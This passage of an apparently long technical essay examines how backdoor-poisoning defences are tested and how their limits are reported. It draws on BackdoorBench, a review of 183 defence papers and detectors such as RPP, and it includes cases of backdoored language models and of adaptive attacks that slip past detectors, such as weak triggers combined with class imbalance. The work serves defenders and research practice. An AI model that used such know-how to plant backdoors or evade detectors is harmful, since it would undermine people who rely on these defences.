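More runs take a lot of computing time. Abad and colleagues' 2,798 experiments took more than 170 days in total, or about an hour and a half each. At that rate, ten models for each of the 20 configurations would take about 12 days, and ten for each of the 180 would take nearly four months. Because one clear failure is enough, a tester with less time could run each configuration once and repeat only those that passed.

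### What a benchmark adds

*BackdoorBench* spares testers much of this work. It provides code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, along with downloadable poisoned datasets and trained models. Its published comparison covers 12 attacks, 16 defences, five poisoning rates, four datasets and four networks. The paper reports 11,492 results, about three quarters of the 15,360 possible combinations.

The main benefit of the benchmark is that it tests every defence against the same attacks on the same networks, so the results are comparable. The results also include each attack without a defence, so readers can use them to answer the first diagnostic question. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, for instance, used seven of the attacks and all four datasets to compare functional attribution with existing methods. Readers can also use the benchmark to identify attacks that are too easy to be informative. For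 example, most defences stopped BadNets, whereas the blended attack, also from 2017, remained difficult for many of them on every dataset.

A benchmark fills only the parts of the table that its attacks cover. *BackdoorBench* classifies its attacks by trigger, labels and whether the attacker controls training, but not by whether the attacker knows the defence. Only four or five of its 20 attacks keep the labels correct. None changes only the labels, although the paper mentions FLIP, an attack that does. The evaluations use image classifiers, so they do not show how well a detector would work on a language model.

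### Failures that the list leaves out

A list built from known assumptions misses any that nobody has noticed. Neither the first table nor the four dimensions include class balance, for example, but mild class imbalance made Spectral Signatures miss many ordinary BadNets samples in Lin and colleagues' tests. A tester who used only the standard dataset could have covered all 180 configurations without finding this failure.

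One remedy is for the tester to randomise settings that seem irrelevant, such as the network, class sizes and image augmentation, and record the choices for each run. This makes individual results noisier, but it can reveal dependencies missing from the list. The list should also include easy attacks. Abad and colleagues tested a clustering-based defence on CIFAR-100 and found that BadNets still worked on 93.8% of triggered images, so a defence designed for difficult attacks may still fail on a simple one.

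Wrong predictions can also reveal missing assumptions. If an attack defeats the detector at a different step from the one the tester predicted, or fails when the tester expected it to succeed, the first table is incomplete. The tester can use the diagnostic questions to find which step to examine.

A second detector that uses a different signal can also reveal failures. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that all feature-based methods are vulnerable to an attacker who imitates normal activations, and they propose functional attribution as a complement. Samples that only one method flags deserve a closer look. The two methods may still share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their disagreement.

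High coverage also does not show that a short list of tests will find most of the failures. *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that tests which activate more of a network's neurons do not necessarily find more defects, so it judges a short list by how many of the full set's failures it finds. Backdoor researchers could do the same by running all 180 configurations once on a small dataset and counting how many of the failures the 20-test list would have found.

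## How papers test and state these limits

A defender with no time to run such tests has to rely on what a detector's developers tested and wrote about its limits. For their November 2025 review of this testing, Abad and colleagues read every paper on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four in security and five in AI, and added two other defences that many later papers use for comparison. For each of the 183 papers, they recorded the attacks, datasets, networks, poisoning rates and reported metrics, and whether the developers tested the defence against an adaptive attacker.

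| What the paper includes | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Source code | About 80% |
| A test with an adaptive attacker | About 58% (AI venues 55%, security venues 67%) |
| Attack success rate | About 65% at AI venues, 80% at security venues |
| Clean accuracy | About 48% at AI venues, 39% at security venues |
| Results on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Running time | About 5% |
| A measure of the attack's stealth | 9 of 183 |

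The 58% is about 106 papers. The difference between the two types of venue is less certain than it looks, because only 48 of the papers come from security venues. If the two types did not really differ, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. The count also includes weak tests. Abad and colleagues point out that testing an adaptive attacker does not by itself show that a defence works.

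Their summary is harsher than these counts in several places. In the introduction, they write that defences are "almost never tested" against adaptive attackers, but more than half of the papers include such a test. In the conclusion, they state that 73% of defences use only MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in the introduction they give the same figure for papers that use either dataset, without the word "only". The weaker claim fits better with their finding that most papers use three datasets.

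They also write that the vast majority of papers test only dirty-label attacks, but give no count. One of the five most common attacks, SIG, keeps labels correct, which suggests that papers test mostly, rather than only, dirty-label attacks. The reliance on old attacks is better documented. The two most common, BadNets and the blended-picture attack, both date from 2017, and none of the top five is newer than 2021.

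### Attack success at different poisoning rates

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 of the defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four networks and five attacks. All five attacks were already published, and none was designed around the defences tested, although they describe the experiment as a test against adaptive, stealthy attacks. One of the five, Narcissus, is a clean-label attack.

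The results depended heavily on the dataset. Metasift, which tries to select a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. It reduced the attack success rate to at most 1.4% and kept clean accuracy at about 71%. On CIFAR-100, with the same default settings, clean accuracy was only about 12%.

The table shows the average attack success rate on CIFAR-100 after six of the defences. The last column gives clean accuracy when the training data contained no poison, which was about 80% without any defence.

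| Defence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| Scale-Up | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% | 62.4% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 71.6% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 55.3% |

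The first row doesn't establish how well Spectral Signatures handles low poisoning rates, because the success rate after a defence also depends on how well the attack worked beforehand, and Abad and colleagues do not report undefended success rates separately for each poisoning rate. Averaged over the rates, the undefended warping attack worked on only 34% to 48% of triggered CIFAR-100 images, and the blended attack on 37% to 51% in three of the four networks. If the undefended average at a 0.5% poisoning rate was 45%, the filter achieved almost nothing, whereas if it was 90%, the filter stopped more than half of the successful attacks.

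The columns also average over different sets of attacks. Narcissus can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5% and 20% must exclude it.

A rate of 0.5% is not low for the target class either. If a dirty-label attack with one target poisons a share r of a dataset with K equal classes, the target class gets about rK poisoned images for every clean one. At 0.5%, that is one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones on CIFAR-10, one for every two on CIFAR-100, and five for every clean one on ImageNet-1K. At this rate on ImageNet-1K, the attacks succeeded 83.5% of the time after the Spectral Signatures defence, and the models classified only 14.0% of clean images correctly.

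Stronger attacks probably don't explain the whole rise in the first row, because the attack success rate after PDB and Trap and Replace fell as the poisoning rate increased. The filter itself probably becomes less effective when poisoned images outnumber clean ones. These results don't show how well it detects small numbers of poisoned samples. Measuring this would require the undefended attack success rate at each poisoning rate and the share of poisoned samples the filter removed.

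Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they ran experiments only on images, left journals and many conferences out of their review, and tested fewer than a tenth of the defences they reviewed. They also used each defence's default settings, which they say probably made several perform worse than they could. Other choices may have made defences look better than they are, because the study selected only defences with public code that ran, and its averages exclude runs that failed or took too long.

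### Four kinds of limit

The review counts what researchers tested but does not cover how they described what they left out or what went wrong. In papers from 2025 and 2026, these limits fall into four kinds, each of which calls for a different response from a defender.

| Kind of limit | Example | What a defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded by the threat model | Lin and colleagues leave out backdoors with several triggers or target classes | Check whether a likely attacker could use one |
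| Untested | Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes to future work | Run the missing test |
| Tested and failed | RPP, the detector by Lin and colleagues, misses nearly half of one attack's poisoned samples when class sizes are very unequal | Avoid that configuration or add another detector |
| Limited by cost | Three defences did not finish within ten hours in the tests by Abad and colleagues | Estimate the cost on the actual data |

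A threat model can reasonably exclude an attack if the attacker lacks the access it requires. Lin and colleagues, for example, exclude attackers who control training, because their detector is meant for someone who collects data from others and trains the model themselves. They also exclude attacks with several triggers or targets, but their reason is that "even empirical detection remains challenging", which concerns the difficulty of the defence rather than the attacker's access. Anyone who can add poisoned images with one target label can usually add images with two, so a defender should treat these attacks as untested.

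Yang and colleagues, who developed the detector SCR, state the same limit more clearly. In their conclusion, they say that the step that looks for classes unlike the rest would have to change.

Statements about missing tests are most useful when they name the exact condition that was not tested. Xu and colleagues explain that, in their experiments on the label-only attack GCB, the attacker gives the trigger generator the true class of each input, and that "inference with an estimated label is not evaluated here". A reader could therefore design an experiment to supply the missing result.

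Some papers do not mention every case they leave untested. SCR's attacker can change both images and labels, but none of the twelve attacks in the evaluation changes labels alone, and the remarks on future work do not mention this. A defender worried about dishonest labellers would have to notice the gap in the list of attacks. That list is often more useful for finding untested cases than the limitations passage.

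Results showing that a defence was tested and failed are the most useful to a defender, but they are easy to miss because they often appear only in a table or an appendix. Lin and colleagues conclude that RPP performs strongly "even in imbalanced scenarios", but in their main results table, detection of some attacks falls as the imbalance grows. When the largest class was twice the size of the others, RPP caught 89.0% of the poisoned samples from ISSBA, an attack with sample-specific triggers. When it was 100 times the size, RPP caught 52.2%. For Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack, the rate fell from 93.8% to 59.2%.

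Four other detectors caught more of the ISSBA samples in the second setting, but they also flagged about 20% to 33% of clean samples, compared with 11.1% for RPP, so RPP may still be the better choice there. However, the accompanying text explains why other detectors get worse with imbalance but not why RPP does.

A limit can also be part of the test set-up. Gao and colleagues report that Patcher, their method for repairing a language model after one reported failure, withstands adaptive attacks. One of these attacks plants two triggers, either of which activates the backdoor. The defender repaired the model twice, finding one trigger each time, and the attack success rate was then 1%. However, Gao and colleagues assumed that the reported prompt contained both triggers. A real report might contain only one. Patcher would then have no example of the other trigger, and the test did not measure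 whether that trigger would still work after the repair.

Hughes and colleagues write in the abstract of *ToxScreen* that ranking tokens by attack success recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. They disclose only in the description of the experiment that they had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. Yang and colleagues mention in the main text that they designed an adaptive attack against SCR, but they give the result only in an appendix. Someone who reads only the main text could easily assume that SCR withstood the attack.

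**Limited by running time and memory.** Only about 5% of papers report running time, so defenders often discover this limit themselves. The functional attribution paper is one that does, giving the time per input. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, three defences did not finish within ten hours: Compatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB. PDB was among the best on the two smaller datasets, so for a large dataset its running time matters more than its detection results. Some other runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory.

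Authors can state only the limits they know about. Lin and colleagues list the assumptions behind RPP's certificate, including the type of noise and the kind of attacker, but readers have to check the proof to find the flaw described earlier.

### What conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to state in a checklist whether their paper discusses its limitations. In the accompanying guidance, NeurIPS encourages a separate limitations section and asks authors to describe strong assumptions and what happens when they do not hold, consider how many datasets and runs support their claims, and discuss how the computation a method needs grows with dataset size. NeurIPS also instructs reviewers not to penalise authors for being honest about limitations.

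The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, goes further and requires papers to include a section titled "Limitations". The section does not count towards the page limit, and organisers can reject a paper that lacks one before review.

These rules make it harder to omit the subject, but they do not guarantee useful detail. An author could satisfy either rule by writing "our method may fail against adaptive attacks". In its guidance, NeurIPS advises authors to give more detail than this but does not require it. Lin and colleagues similarly do not claim "absolute security against all adaptive or out-of-scope attacks". No detector provides absolute security, so this disclaimer does not help a defender choose between RPP and another method.

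In the same passage, Lin and colleagues give a more informative warning that the detector may wrongly flag more samples in some classes than in others if the clean images used to set RPP's threshold are unrepresentative. This identifies an assumption and the consequence of breaking it, but a measurement of how uneven the false alarms become would make it even more useful.

The review by Abad and colleagues is only indirect evidence of how authors respond to such rules. It covers NeurIPS, but it records which experiments authors ran, not how they described their limitations. Authors can test an adaptive attacker and leave the poor result in an appendix, or test none and say so clearly.

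### Rewriting a vague statement

A useful statement of a limit includes the configuration where the detector failed, the assumption the attack breaks, the evidence, the size of the effect, and what remains untested. The configuration should cover the choices listed earlier for the tests, plus the dataset and network. The size of the effect needs a baseline, because "caught 71% of poisoned samples" could be an improvement or a failure.

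Applied to RPP, "our method may fail against adaptive attacks" could become:

On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18 network, RPP detects fewer poisoned samples when an attacker uses a weaker patch trigger and poisons 10% of the training data. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the others, RPP caught 71.0% of poisoned samples and flagged 22.8% of clean ones, compared with 100% and 9.2% for an ordinary patch attack. At 200 times, it caught 46.5% of poisoned samples. Without the defence, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered images. RPP assumes that noise changes predictions less for triggered images than for clean ones. The weaker trigger probably reduces this difference, but the experiment did not measure it. The tests do not cover backdoors with several triggers or target classes, or attackers who can poison the clean images used to set the threshold.

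All these figures come from the paper by Lin and colleagues, but readers have to combine two tables and several passages to find them. The comparison with an ordinary patch attack helps separate the effects of class imbalance and a weaker trigger. RPP caught every poisoned sample in the patch attack despite the imbalance, and nearly all of those with the weaker trigger when the classes were equal. The detection rate was low when the weaker trigger and imbalance occurred together.

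Even with equal classes, however, RPP flagged 15.9% of clean samples in the weak-trigger test. A defender with balanced data would therefore lose many clean images, while one with very unequal classes would also miss much of the poison.

Lin and colleagues report that RPP's threshold is about 0.5 when classes are the same size and about 0.001 when the largest class is 200 times the size of the others. About 5% of clean images fall below the threshold, so when imbalance is severe, noise must hardly change the model's predictions on some clean images, which makes them resemble triggered ones. Further work could test whether this explains the failure by comparing the scores of clean and poisoned samples in the weak-trigger test.

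The statement is longer than the original, but most of it could fit in one row of a table. Authors could also publish the table as a data file so that defenders could search for configurations like their own.

### Whether precise statements help attackers

Defenders can use a statement of a detector's limits to decide when to avoid it, but attackers can use the same statement to predict when it will fail. Lin and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the principle behind RPP could help attackers design triggers that evade it. A report of a tested failure would save attackers the work of finding one, and could help those with limited skill choose a published attack. Defenders may not be able to respond quickly, because replacing a detector can mean rechecking a large dataset and retraining the model.

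However, an attacker who knows the detector already has most of this information. In their adaptive tests, Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how RPP scores samples and can choose the trigger's strength, the poisoning rate and the labels. Such an attacker would try a weaker trigger early on. About 80% of defence papers also come with source code, which an attacker can use to test attacks privately. Leaving the result out of the paper would therefore delay a capable attacker only slightly.

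Vague statements of a detector's limits hurt defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can keep trying until one configuration works, but a defender has to choose a detector before knowing which attack will come. A defender whose classes are very unequal in size needs to know that RPP's detection rate can fall below half when deciding whether to compare it with other methods, add a second detector, or collect more examples of the rare classes. The warning that adaptive attacks may succeed doesn't help with these decisions, because it applies equally to every option.

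A precise statement of a defence's limits also makes a paper's results look weaker, so an author may have reasons other than security for leaving it out. If readers accepted the risk of helping attackers as a general excuse, they could not tell whether an author left the statement out for security or to make the results look stronger.

How much a stated limitation helps an attacker depends on how much detail it gives. To choose a detector, a defender needs to know the type of attack, the affected configuration and how much detection measurably fell, but doesn't need a finished trigger or a set of optimised poisoned images. Other researchers may need those materials to check the result. Some researchers already publish far more than a limitation statement would contain. Xu and colleagues released the code for their attack, and Hughes and colleagues released their backdoored language models.

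The case for withholding information is stronger when a failure affects a particular system in use and attackers could not easily find it themselves, for instance because the operator keeps the detector's design secret. Researchers can then tell the operator first and publish once the operator has had time to respond, as is usual in software security. A published detector with public code has no single operator to warn, and the people who need the information are unknown defenders who may be about to use the detector.
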